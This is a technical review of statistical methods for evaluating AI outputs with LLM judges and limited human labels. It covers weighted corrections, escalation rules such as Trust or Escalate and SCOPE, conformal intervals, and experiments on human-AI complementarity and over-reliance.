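|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 4.0% |
| 30% | 30.0% | 26.9% |
| 41% | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| 70% | 64.5% | 72.6% |
| 90% | 81.8% | 95.5% |

The audit is therefore informative about the benchmark as a whole but much less so about a system with a very different pass rate.

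Reweighting by verdict alone is also incomplete, because the audit sampled equally from every subject area. Sports made up a sixth of the audited answers but only three of the 68 tasks. A full correction would need a weight for every combination of subject, model and verdict. The 60 combinations have an average of seven or eight audited answers each, so their estimated error rates would be very uncertain.

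Taking half the sample from each kind of verdict was close to ideal here, since the square-root rule would give about 51% of the checks to passes. But that rule would lower the variance by only about 4% compared with a proportional sample, because the judge's two error rates are fairly similar. The audit also tested how well the judge matched single answers to a reference, so although the analyses are long, nobody had to assess a long text as a whole.

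### Leaving out unhelpful verdicts

Developers can also keep the human sample as it is and ignore the judge where its scores are misleading. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, call this filtered prediction-powered inference. For an average, the estimate is

*h* + λ(*g_N,S* − *g_n,S*)

This is the usual weighted correction, except that the judge's scores count as zero outside a chosen set of items, *S*. The same rule applies to labelled and unlabelled items, so the judge's bias still cancels out.

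In their example, a prediction is high for both unusually good and unusually bad items. Its overall correlation with quality is zero, so the ordinary method gives it no weight. Among items of above-average quality, however, higher predictions go with higher quality. Using only the predictions for these items lowers the variance by up to 16% when the labels contain no noise and unlabelled items are plentiful.

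A judge of reports could have the same problem if it ranked short reports well but ranked long ones higher when they were padded. Its scores might look useless overall, but the developer could still use them for the short reports. Filtering reports this way requires something known about every report, such as its length or topic.

Xu and Sun use the human labels to find the useful set and prove that their method is more precise than the ordinary one when there are enough labels. But with 100 labels, a developer could easily mistake a chance pattern for a group in which the judge is reliable. Filtering also cannot correct the judge's individual verdicts on the items it leaves out.

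### Choosing a representative subset

*Metric Match*, published in June 2026, addresses a different problem. Unell and colleagues wanted to estimate how strongly a judge's scores correlate with human scores from as few as 5 to 50 human labels. A small random sample can easily include too many items on which the two agree. The researchers therefore use other AI models as stand-ins for the missing human scores:

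1. The judge and several other models score every item.
2. The method calculates the judge's average correlation with the other models over all items.
3. It draws 20 random subsets of the size that people can afford to label.
4. It picks the subset in which the judge's correlation with the other models is closest to the value for all items.
5. People label that subset, and the researchers calculate the judge's correlation with the human scores.

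The method selects a typical set of items rather than the items the judge is likely to have scored wrongly. It does not use weights, and its estimate is not guaranteed to be unbiased, but the total error may be smaller.

Unell and colleagues tested the method on news summaries, stories, medical texts and summaries of medical studies. They used 300 items from each collection, with 15 sets of human ratings in total. Five models took turns as the judge while the other four provided the stand-in scores. Across 40 trials for each combination, the average error was 18.7% lower than with random selection, and reaching the same error took 32.5% fewer labels.

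| Measure of agreement | Reduction in average error |
|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation | 26.7% |
| Spearman's ρ | 21.0% |
| Kendall's τ | 17.9% |
| Krippendorff's α | 9.1% |

In one case, the method needed 25 labels instead of 50. Unell and colleagues estimated that this saved $1,041.67, assuming five minutes per label and $500 an hour. The ScholarQA-CS2 experts would have needed six or seven hours to read 25 reports, but it is unclear whether the method would save as many labels on long reports.

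The advantage is also much less certain in a single study than these averages suggest. Metric Match had a lower average error than random selection in 84% of the comparisons, but it was closer to the truth in only about 54% of individual trials. With 50 labels, it was closer in fewer than half of the trials for two of the four measures.

Unell and colleagues prove that the chance of winning a trial depends on how the chosen subset ranks among the 20 candidates when judged by the true human scores:

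chance of winning = 1 − (average rank)/21

A random subset has an average rank of 10.5. A win rate of 54% implies an average rank of about 9.7, which is only slightly better. The larger reduction in average error suggests that the method helps mainly by avoiding very unrepresentative subsets.

This method's success depends on whether the other models rate outputs much as people do. If all the models overrate well-presented reports that contain errors, a subset can match the correlations between the models perfectly and still misrepresent how well the judge agrees with experts. The risk is greater with long outputs, where faults are easier to miss.

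Metric Match also performed better than stratified sampling, but that comparison is not evidence against the weighted designs above, because the stratified baseline calculated the correlation without weights. It took equal numbers of items from each level of the judge's scores, so if a judge gave very few low scores, the sample would contain too many of them.

### Choosing which models to compare

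Evaluators can also concentrate human votes on particular models. Chatbot Arena decides which two models' answers each user sees, so it can collect more votes where the ranking is unclear. The ranking was very unclear in an October 2026 snapshot of its mathematics leaderboard, where the plausible ranks of the model in first place ran from 1 to 29.

Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, combine such votes with an AI judge's verdicts. They give every model a score β and use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that users prefer model *i* to model *j* is

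1 / (1 + e^−(β_i − β_j))

One score per model cannot describe real preferences exactly, since a model may be better at mathematics and worse at poetry. The best-fitting scores therefore depend on how often the website compares each pair of models. If it compares the leading models more often, those pairs have more influence on the scores, and the ranking can be wrong even with unlimited votes. The PP-Rank method prevents this by weighting each vote by the inverse of the chance that the website would choose that pair at that moment.

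Sargent and colleagues tested it on ten models' answers to about 64,000 chat prompts. In each trial, they collected 10,000 simulated votes and used the average scores of ten AI judges on 30,000 further prompts. Nine times out of ten, the simulated website compared two of the five leading models. Otherwise it picked any pair at random. Each pair that included a weaker model had about a 0.2% chance of being picked, so a vote on it counted about 41 times as much as a vote on a pair of leading models.

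The researchers calculated 90% confidence intervals for the differences between models' scores. The table shows how often the intervals contained the true difference for the pair of models with the worst result.

| Method | Share of intervals containing the true difference |
|---|---|
| Votes without weights | 40% |
| Votes and judge without weights (PPI++) | 0% |
| Votes with weights | 88% |
| Votes and judge with weights (PP-Rank) | 88% |

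Adding the judge to the weighted votes lowered the mean squared error by 36%, about as much as collecting 55% more votes would. The share of trials with a completely correct ranking rose from 29% to 36%.

A separate experiment shows how much of the gain came from choosing the pairs. In 38% of trials, 10,000 votes on random pairs were enough to establish which model was best. Concentrating votes on models that might still be the best raised this share to 52%, and adding the judge raised it to 74%.

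These results are probably optimistic for real users, because the "human" votes came from a reward model, another AI system trained to score answers. AI judges may agree with a reward model more often than with real users. In Han and Kim's study, the judges matched real users' single votes poorly.

An accurate judge can also let a website compare expensive models less often. However, Sargent and colleagues prove that the website must still sometimes compare every pair to avoid losing precision, unless the judge reproduces human votes perfectly. If the chance of selecting a pair falls towards zero, the error in that pair's estimated win rate shrinks more slowly than usual as votes accumulate.

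They measured the possible savings in a fully artificial simulation with four models, priced from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens. They reduced the number of random comparisons as far as they could while keeping the ranking about as precise as one based on votes alone.

| Judge's correlation with true preference probabilities | Saving in the cost of running the models |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 52.6% |
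| 0.95 | 40.7% |
| 0.71 | 14.3% |
| 0.32 | 2.0% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

The largest saving requires a judge that outputs the exact probability of every preference. Even then, the simulation used the same 5,000 human votes, so the method saved money on generating answers but didn't reduce the time people spent reading them.

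## Tests of rules for sending single verdicts to a human

A corrected average doesn't help someone who has to rely on a single verdict, so doubtful verdicts need to go to a human. The leading rules for choosing which verdicts to send can keep the error rate among accepted verdicts close to a chosen limit, but in tests they often accepted only about half of the verdicts. All of these tests used short texts, from sentence pairs to chat answers and news summaries.

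### The Trust or Escalate algorithm

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a rule for pairwise judges. The developer decides how often accepted verdicts may disagree with human preferences, and the rule works out how confident the judge has to be:

1. People give their preferences on a set of calibration pairs, usually 500.
2. The judge sees up to five examples of one annotator's past preferences and predicts which text in a new pair that annotator would prefer. It does the same for several other annotators. The average probability of the favoured text is the judge's confidence.
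3. The developer starts with a very high confidence threshold, counts how many of the accepted verdicts disagree with the human preferences, and calculates an upper limit for the true disagreement rate.
4. The developer lowers the threshold in small steps and keeps the last value before the upper limit exceeds the target.
5. On new pairs, the judge's verdict stands if its confidence reaches the threshold. Otherwise the pair goes to a stronger model with its own threshold.

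If *k* of *n* accepted verdicts disagree with people, the upper limit in step 3 is the largest rate *R* for which

P(Bin(*n*, *R*) ≤ *k*) ≥ δ

Here Bin(*n*, *R*) is the number of disagreements among *n* verdicts when the true rate is *R*. The developer chooses δ, the risk that the true rate is above the limit, and Jung and colleagues set it to 10%.

Suppose 10 of 200 accepted verdicts disagree with people. The observed rate is 5%, but the upper limit is 7.6%, so the threshold meets a target of 10% but not 5%. With one disagreement in 20, the limit would be 18%. Even a judge that never disagreed with people would need 45 accepted verdicts to bring the limit below 5%, and 230 to bring it below 1%. For long reports, the calibration labels alone would take a lot of time to collect. At the pace of the ScholarQA-CS2 experts, reading both reports in 500 pairs would take about 260 hours.

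Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. They repeated each test 1,000 times with different calibration sets. The last column shows the results when they used only GPT-4 and chose the threshold from the observed disagreement rate, without the upper limit.

| Texts | Target agreement | Coverage | Runs that met the target | Runs that met it without the upper limit |
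|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of online posts (TL;DR) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 47.5% |
| Chat answers (Chatbot Arena) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 54.4% |
| Chat answers, ties allowed (Auto-J) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 56.5% |

The rule met its target in about 90% of runs, as guaranteed when δ is set to 10%. A threshold based on the observed rate alone missed the target about half the time, because it left no margin for chance error in the calibration set. When GPT-4 judged every Chatbot Arena pair, it agreed with people on 78% of them, so the rule raised agreement by leaving out the doubtful pairs.

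### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the average accepted verdict on items like those in the calibration set, not to any single verdict. If a developer compares 1,000 pairs at 63% coverage and 85% agreement, about 95 of the 630 accepted verdicts will be wrong, and the developer won't know which ones.

A rule that sends only low-confidence verdicts to a human will miss the judge's confident errors. Qwen3-Max may have made such an error when it mistook one streaming feature for another and gave a report 8.85. If it was fully confident in that verdict, no threshold would have caught the mistake. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) warns that a judge can make confident errors even when it has the relevant knowledge.

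The error rate can also be much higher in one group of items than in another. A rule with 90% agreement overall could be unreliable on oncology reports if they made up a small part of the calibration set.

Agreement is an especially weak target for pass/fail verdicts. The useless judge in the earlier example passed all 100 reports and still had 90% agreement. With enough calibration reports, a rule that allows slightly more than 10% disagreement would accept every one of that judge's verdicts. Developers can avoid this by setting separate thresholds and targets for passes and fails.

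Jung and colleagues also tested the rule on outputs from new models. They divided the models in Chatbot Arena into two groups, calibrated on one and tested on the other. With a target of 85%, the rule still succeeded in 91% of runs, although coverage fell to 55%. But the split was random, so the new models were no harder to judge on average. A developer who calibrates on last year's systems and then evaluates a much better one has less reason to expect the guarantee to hold.

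### When a person takes the last step

The last model in the cascade also abstains when it is unsure, so 37% of the Chatbot Arena pairs received no verdict. A person can decide these pairs, but coverage then matters much more. Sending a pair from a small model to a larger one costs little, whereas people would need roughly 190 hours to compare 37% of 1,000 pairs of research reports.

People are also less reliable on the pairs that the cascade leaves undecided. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human preferences per pair on a sample from Chatbot Arena, with a target agreement of 90%. On average, 90% of annotators chose the majority's answer on accepted pairs, but only 82% did on undecided ones. If a single annotator decided each undecided pair, about 18% of those verdicts would differ from the majority's, which is more than the 10% disagreement allowed for the judge. Escalated items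 may therefore need two or three experts each, or a specialist with more time.

Having people check only the escalated items, like having them check only flagged reports, can't show how good the accepted verdicts are, so people also need to check a random sample of the accepted verdicts.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* adds a cheaper step before human review. When its judge is uncertain about an answer to a factual question, it searches the web, and it flags the answer for human review only if it is still uncertain. This should help when the judge lacks a fact it can look up, but less when experts disagree about what makes a good report.

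### SCOPE

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a simpler signal. The judge compares two texts in both orders, and the method averages the probabilities that it assigns to the first text being better. If this average is *p*, the uncertainty is its entropy:

*s* = −[*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)]

The uncertainty ranges from 0, when the judge is certain, to 0.69, when it is evenly divided. A judge that favours a text with a probability of 0.95 in both orders has an uncertainty of 0.20. If the probability falls to 0.35 when the texts swap places, the average probability is 0.65 and the uncertainty rises to 0.65.

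SCOPE then accepts as many verdicts as possible while keeping

(disagreements + 1) / accepted verdicts ≤ target

on the calibration set. For 10 disagreements in 200 verdicts, this gives 5.5%, compared with the 7.6% limit in *Trust or Escalate*. The lower figure comes with a weaker promise. Badshah and colleagues aim to keep the error rate below the target on average over many possible calibration sets, so a developer with one calibration set could easily exceed it.

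The proof of this weaker guarantee also has a gap. It assumes that a new item and a calibration item are equally likely to be errors at the chosen threshold, but the rule chose that threshold because the calibration items had few errors there. Suppose a judge is wrong 15% of the time at every level of confidence, so that no threshold can bring its error rate down to 10%. There is about a 20% chance (0.85¹⁰) that its ten most confident calibration verdicts are all right. The rule would then accept new verdicts with similar confidence, because (0 + 1)/10 is 10%, but 15% of them would be wrong. *Trust or Escalate* would reject this threshold because its upper limit on the error rate after ten correct verdicts is 21%.

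The gap seems to matter little when confidence is informative and the calibration set is large. The main tests used 1,000 calibration pairs and a target error rate of 10%, and the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%. Coverage varied much more. The table shows the results for one judge, Qwen2.5-14B.

| Test set | Accuracy on all pairs | Coverage at a 10% target |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87% | 89% |
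| Chatbot Arena | 79% | 47% |
| MT-Bench | 77% | 50% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety of answers) | 68% | 20% |
| JudgeBench | 60% | 11% |

Judges of whole research reports usually agree with experts between 50% and 75% of the time, similar to the rates in the lower rows. If the pattern holds for long texts, a 10% target would send most reports to people. A stricter target sends even more verdicts to people. For Llama 3.1 70B on MT-Bench, lowering the target from 10% to 5% reduced coverage from 54% to 7%.

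Badshah and colleagues report that SCOPE accepted 25% to 54% of MT-Bench verdicts, compared with 17% to 23% for *Trust or Escalate*. Part of this advantage comes from SCOPE's weaker guarantee. Their version of *Trust or Escalate* also differed from the original. It counted the simulated annotators' votes, which allows only three levels of confidence, whereas Jung and colleagues averaged probabilities.

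A threshold calibrated on easy items did not keep errors within the promised limit on harder ones. When Badshah and colleagues set the threshold on RewardBench and applied it to MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena, between 15% and 20% of accepted verdicts were wrong. Calibrating on harder items and then judging easier ones kept errors within the limit but sent more verdicts to humans than necessary. A developer who calibrates on short answers should therefore expect the threshold to accept too many wrong verdicts on long reports.

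Errors in the human labels have a large effect too. Reversing 5% of the calibration labels at random reduced coverage for Llama 3.1 70B on MT-Bench from 55% to 15%, and reversing 10% reduced it to 2%. The error rate among accepted verdicts also fell, so random mistakes made the rule too cautious. Mistakes that raters share with the judge, such as favouring the better-looking report, instead make the rule accept too many verdicts.

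### Intervals around a score

*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to estimate how far the human score might be from the judge's. This method uses past errors to put an interval around each new score.

In the simplest version, people score a calibration set, and the developer sorts the differences between their scores and the judge's by size. With 99 items and a target of 90%, the 90th smallest difference becomes the margin on either side of the judge's score. If the margin is 0.8 points, a judge's score of 4 becomes an interval from 3.2 to 4.8. At least 90% of such intervals will contain the human score if the new items resemble the calibration set.

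This version gives every item the same margin, so it cannot show which scores are doubtful. Sheng and colleagues therefore tested methods that adjust each interval's width using the probabilities the judge assigned to each rating. They also widened intervals to the nearest ratings people could give, which brought in some human scores that had fallen just outside.

On news summaries, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and the researchers' preferred method, the intervals contained close to 90% of human scores before this widening. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average width was 0.7 points for consistency with the article but 2.6 points, nearly two thirds of the scale, for coherence. When the judge gives a summary a 3 for coherence, the human score could therefore be almost anything from poor to good.

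The intervals were less reliable on short reasoning problems, where each dataset had only about 200 items and half went into calibration. They contained 84% to 86% of human scores before widening and 87% to 90% after.

Sheng and colleagues suggest that a person review any score with a wide interval. However, the 90% guarantee covers all intervals together, so if a developer accepts only narrow ones, fewer than 90% of those may contain the human score. This use would need its own calibration, as in the pairwise rules. The intervals can still improve the scores. For fluency, replacing GPT-4o mini's score with the middle of the interval reduced the average error from 2.0 points to 0.5, mostly because the judge had been consistently wrong in one direction.

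### Which signals reveal errors

An escalation rule has low coverage if its signal can't tell right verdicts from wrong ones. The table shows each signal's AUC for this task, where 0.5 is chance. The first column of results comes from Badshah and colleagues, and the second from Jung and colleagues, who used chat answers from AlpacaEval.

| Signal | Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench | GPT-4 on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
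| Confidence that the judge states | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Agreement among five repeated samples | 0.46 | – |
| Simulated annotators | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Same verdict in both orders | 0.68 | – |
| Probability of the verdict in one run | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Average probability over both orders | 0.78 | – |

Stated confidence was close to useless for identifying wrong verdicts, and repeated sampling did no better. The majority verdict of five samples was still right more often than the two-order method (84% against 77%). *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) lists bias, instability, overconfidence and high cost as common problems with signals based on probabilities, stated confidence and repeated runs.

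Swapping the order of the texts helps mainly when the judge has a strong position bias. For Llama 3.1 70B on MT-Bench, averaging both orders raised the AUC only from 0.741 to 0.744. Chen and colleagues' results on creative writing showed that verdicts that stay the same after a swap can still often be wrong.

Simulated annotators may work mainly by varying the examples rather than by imitating particular people. When Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' preferences with random ones, GPT-4's AUC on AlpacaEval was still 0.705, compared with 0.723 for real preferences and 0.642 for the simple probability. Varying the examples accounted for about three quarters of the gain over the simple probability, and imitation for the rest.

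The annotators are also all the same model, so they can make the same mistakes. Disagreement between judges built on different models might reveal more errors, but neither group tested it as a way to choose which verdicts to send to a human. Even different models can make the same mistake if they all lack the same specialist knowledge.

The better signals are harder to use on long outputs. Simulating five annotators, each with five example pairs, would take about 555,000 input tokens for one verdict on two reports of average LongJudgeBench length. SCOPE needs only about 37,000, but it requires access to the judge's internal probabilities, which some providers do not offer. In the tests, the judge also had to give its verdict without writing its reasoning first, which may suit chat answers better than reports.

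### Separating ignorance from disagreement

Most of these signals combine two kinds of uncertainty. The judge may lack the information to predict experts' verdicts on a report, or it may correctly predict that the experts will disagree. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, calls the first epistemic uncertainty and the second aleatoric uncertainty. More expert labels reduce only the first, so Lail argues that developers should collect them where epistemic uncertainty is high.

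In his method, the judge predicts how a group of experts would divide between the possible labels. A statistical model treats that prediction as if it were worth a certain number of human labels, called its trust, and adds the real labels. If the judge predicts a share *q* for one label, its trust is λ, and *c* of *n* experts have chosen that label, the combined estimate is

(λ*q* + *c*) / (λ + *n*)

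The model uses the labels already collected to estimate how reliable the judge is on different items, based partly on how similar each item's text is to the labelled texts. The total uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the combined estimate, splits exactly into the two parts.

Suppose the judge predicts that experts will split evenly over whether each of two reports is adequate, and its prediction is given the weight of five expert labels. No expert has labelled the first report, while ten have labelled the second and split five to five. Total uncertainty is 0.69 for both, so a rule based on it would treat them alike. But the epistemic part is 0.09 for the first report and only 0.03 for the second, because the experts have already confirmed that they disagree about the second, so the next label is more useful on the first.

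### The dice test

Lail first tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice whose true probabilities he knew. GPT-5.6 Terra read a description of each die and predicted how often each side would come up. Between zero and ten rolls of each die stood in for the human labels. Error is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of the three sides, and can range from 0 to 2.

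| Information in the description | Judge's error | Stated confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Direction of the bias | 0.34 or 0.41 | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

(The paper gives two different errors for the third row.)

The judge's stated confidence was highest when it had no information, perhaps because it treated the dice as fair. With nearly complete information, its predictions were almost perfect, but its stated confidence was only about 15. Escalating the dice with the lowest stated confidence was no better than choosing at random.

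The two parts of the uncertainty behaved as intended. The epistemic part had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the true error and only 0.08 with the true randomness of the dice, while the aleatoric part had a correlation of −0.12 with the error and 0.45 with the randomness. But the statistical model's inputs included which of the four kinds of description each die had. This was a very good clue to how much information the judge lacked, and developers won't have it for real reports. Total uncertainty also tracked the error fairly well, with a correlation of 0.57.

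### The ChaosNLI test

The second test used real human disagreement. ChaosNLI contains pairs of short sentences, and 100 people have labelled each pair according to whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Lail used 3,113 pairs and revealed zero to ten labels for each. He then used each rule to select 10% of the pairs for further labelling, and measured how much closer the new labels brought the estimates to a separate set of 50 labels per pair.

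| Rule for choosing pairs | Total error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest epistemic uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Largest expected gain from one label | 12.7 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty in the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty, but total uncertainty was no better than choosing at random. Simply labelling the pairs that had the fewest labels did about as well as the full method (difference 0.7, 95% interval −6.3 to 7.1).

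The result is also less certain than the top row suggests. Lail planned to test the rule based on the expected gain from one label, but its advantage of 4.5 over total uncertainty was inconclusive (interval −2.2 to 9.4). The comparison with the best result was exploratory. The gains were small for every rule, since 15.0 units over 311 pairs is about 0.05 per pair, compared with the judge's average error of 0.46.

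The method had little chance of beating the simple rule, because the judge was about equally unfamiliar with all the sentence pairs. The model gave nearly every prediction the same weight, equivalent to about five labels, so the number of existing labels largely determined the ranking. The test shows that spreading labels around is useful, but it does not show that distance from labelled examples indicates how unfamiliar a case is to the judge. On HealthBench, representations of the text could not predict which cases physicians would disagree about, but physician disagreement is a different question from the judge's unfamiliarity with a case.

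Developers who need a verdict on every report cannot ignore the disputed ones. If experts are evenly divided on a report, developers may learn little from one more label, but accepting the judge's verdict would hide the disagreement. They could ask a panel to decide, or tell the reader that experts disagree.

### The missing dataset

Lail says that no public dataset can show whether his method is better than labelling the least-labelled items first. Such a dataset would need items that vary in how familiar they are to the judge, so that trust in the judge should vary too, and enough human labels per item to tell real disagreement between people from the judge's unfamiliarity with an item. He recommends specifying the comparison with the simple rule before anyone sees the results.

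For research reports, the collection could cover both common topics and narrow specialities, and many qualified experts could read each report. If 20 experts read each of 200 reports at the pace of the ScholarQA-CS2 raters, the labelling would take 1,000 to 1,100 hours and cost more than $30,000 at those raters' average pay. Finding 20 qualified experts for each narrow speciality might be harder than paying them.

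## Experiments that combine human and AI rating

People and AI judges can be more accurate together than either is alone, but the gains in experiments have been small when the AI was already the better rater. Showing people evidence the AI has found before they decide may help them, but showing them its verdict can lead them to repeat its mistakes. A rater who has seen the verdict also can't validate the AI judge independently.

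### Handing over uncertain sentences

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested combining human and AI rating at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate. People trained in fact-checking provided the correct answers, with three votes per sentence.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded badly formatted runs, leaving about 33 per sentence. They took the majority verdict as the AI's answer and the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

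In the first round, 475 crowdworkers rated the same sentences without help, with about 5.5 ratings per sentence. The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, single crowdworkers on 75.1%, and the crowd's majority on 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority without explaining the difference.)

The order reversed on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or less. There the AI was right on 60.5% and the crowd's majority on 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore used the majority's verdict on these sentences and the AI's on the other 1,638. The total accuracy is the AI's overall accuracy plus the share of sentences handed over, multiplied by the people's lead on them:

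87.7% + (280 / 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 87.7% + 1.6% = 89.3%

That is about 30 more correct verdicts. At the crowdworkers' average pace, rating the 280 sentences would take about 61 hours, or about two hours for each additional correct verdict.

The AI made about 236 errors. More than half of them, about 125, were in high-confidence verdicts that were kept without human review.

The researchers also chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave close to the highest accuracy on these same sentences. They had no separate data to test it on and no safety margin like the one in *Trust or Escalate*, so 89.3% is probably slightly too high. But the choice of threshold cannot explain the whole gain, because a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

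### Evidence without a verdict

In the second round, Jain and colleagues tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They compared ten separate groups of about 72 crowdworkers. One group worked without help. Eight groups saw different parts of the AI's output, such as its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict or confidence. The last group saw a "debate" made up of two AI-written arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't.

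The table shows three of the groups on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The 45% and the last column are estimates calculated from the published figures.

| What raters saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall | Agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 58% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 62% |
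| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | 45% | 69.8% | 74% |

Raters over-rely on an AI assistant when they are less accurate on the cases it gets wrong than they would be without help. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts over-relied on it. They accepted more of its correct answers but also more of its errors, so their overall accuracy barely improved. Showing only the verdict and a confidence score also caused over-reliance. Showing the verdict alone seemed to have a similar effect, but the result was inconclusive.

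Search results with selected quotations helped raters when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The quotations came word for word from web pages, so raters could still learn from them if the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion. Raters also had to reach their own conclusion. Search results without selected quotations made little difference (68.7%). The debate also made little difference (64.9%), perhaps because it was so long that raters ignored it.

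Raters still over-relied on the AI when offered extra pay for accuracy. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unassisted raters on cases the AI got wrong.

Evidence alone was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy (*p* = 0.023), but this result is weaker than it first appears because the researchers compared nine forms of help with the same unaided group. If none of them had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one *p*-value this low would still appear about 19% of the time.

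### The effect of practice

Jain and colleagues then repeated the evidence-only experiment with 264 raters and about six ratings per sentence, enough for a useful majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, 24 points more than the AI. These make up 14.6% of all sentences, so using the majority vote for them adds about 3.5 points to the AI's overall accuracy of 87.7%. The reported combined accuracy is 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the first round's unaided raters.

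Practice probably explains part of that difference, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. Single unaided raters were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences in a third round, up from 67.3% in the second and almost as good as the 75.1% for single raters in the repeated evidence experiment. With majority votes from the practised, unaided raters, the combined accuracy was 90.3%, even though each sentence had fewer ratings.

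Evidence no longer helped significantly in the third round, where it brought the total to 90.5%. Showing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered single raters' accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. An assistant tested on beginners may therefore turn out to be useless or harmful a few weeks later.

### A smaller gain on harder questions

The approach barely worked in a follow-up with more varied tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 crowdworkers on existing test questions about science, factual knowledge, long passages and deception. This time the researchers set the confidence thresholds on 40% of the questions and measured accuracy on the other 952.

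The AI alone was right on 68.9% of these questions, the crowd's majority on 49.9%, and the best combination on 69.3%. The combination's gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone is about four questions, which is too few to distinguish from chance in a study of this size.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect routing would have reached 77.8% accuracy. The AI's confidence was also a poor way to identify those questions. On the deception tasks, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The human raters were not experts, and specialists might have helped more on the science questions.

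On a subset of low-confidence questions, raters also saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. It rose 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain was inconclusive. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the DeepMind definition, because raters did no worse on the AI's errors than they had without help. The assistance did little to help them catch those errors, however.

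### Assisted review of code and reports

OpenAI had already tried AI assistance on a longer task, code review. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out errors in code. Contractors, who typically had five years of Python experience, reviewed code written by ChatGPT, taking about 50 minutes per review. For the assisted reviews, the form already contained CriticGPT's comments, which the contractors could keep, edit or delete.

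To measure success, the researchers had other contractors insert bugs into some of the code and describe them. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than unaided contractors did. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many as CriticGPT alone, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they helped more by removing false alarms than by finding bugs it had missed.

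Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, studied assisted checking of claims from full research reports. They recruited experts with PhD-level training, had AI agents write reports on questions from the experts' fields, and asked the experts to check about 40 claims per report. Some claims were hidden tests with known answers. The main test set included 143 of these hidden claims, and the researchers had inserted errors into 120 of them.

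The checking had three steps:

1. The experts labelled the claims without AI help.
2. An AI fact-checker gave its own verdicts with evidence. Where it disagreed with the current label, an expert compared the arguments and changed the label if the AI's case was stronger.
3. The experts repeated the review with two stronger AI fact-checkers.

The experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% without help to 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9% after the three reviews. Working alone, they missed at least 33 of the 120 inserted errors, even though they knew the task included hidden tests.

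Most of the hidden claims were false, so a checker who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The study also had no group that took a second look without AI, so part of the improvement may come from spending more time with the same reports. On the main test set, the three reviews added about half as much expert time as the first labelling had taken.

The researchers also estimated the final accuracy if experts reviewed only a random share of the disagreements in each round. It was 89.5% when they reviewed three quarters and 85.3% when they reviewed half. A developer with a small budget could therefore skip some of the reviews, at least when several rounds are possible.

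### How a shown verdict changes measured agreement

The published percentages from the first *DeepFact* review correspond to these counts:

| | Expert right at first | Expert wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 64 claims, all still right after the review | 40 claims, 32 of them corrected |
| AI wrong | 23 claims, 4 of them changed to the wrong verdict | 16 claims, none corrected |

The experts accepted most of the AI's good corrections and resisted most of its bad ones. After the review they were more accurate than the AI, which was right on 73% of the claims. But experts who review disagreements have little reason to revisit claims that they and the AI both got wrong, and they changed none of their ratings on those 16 claims.

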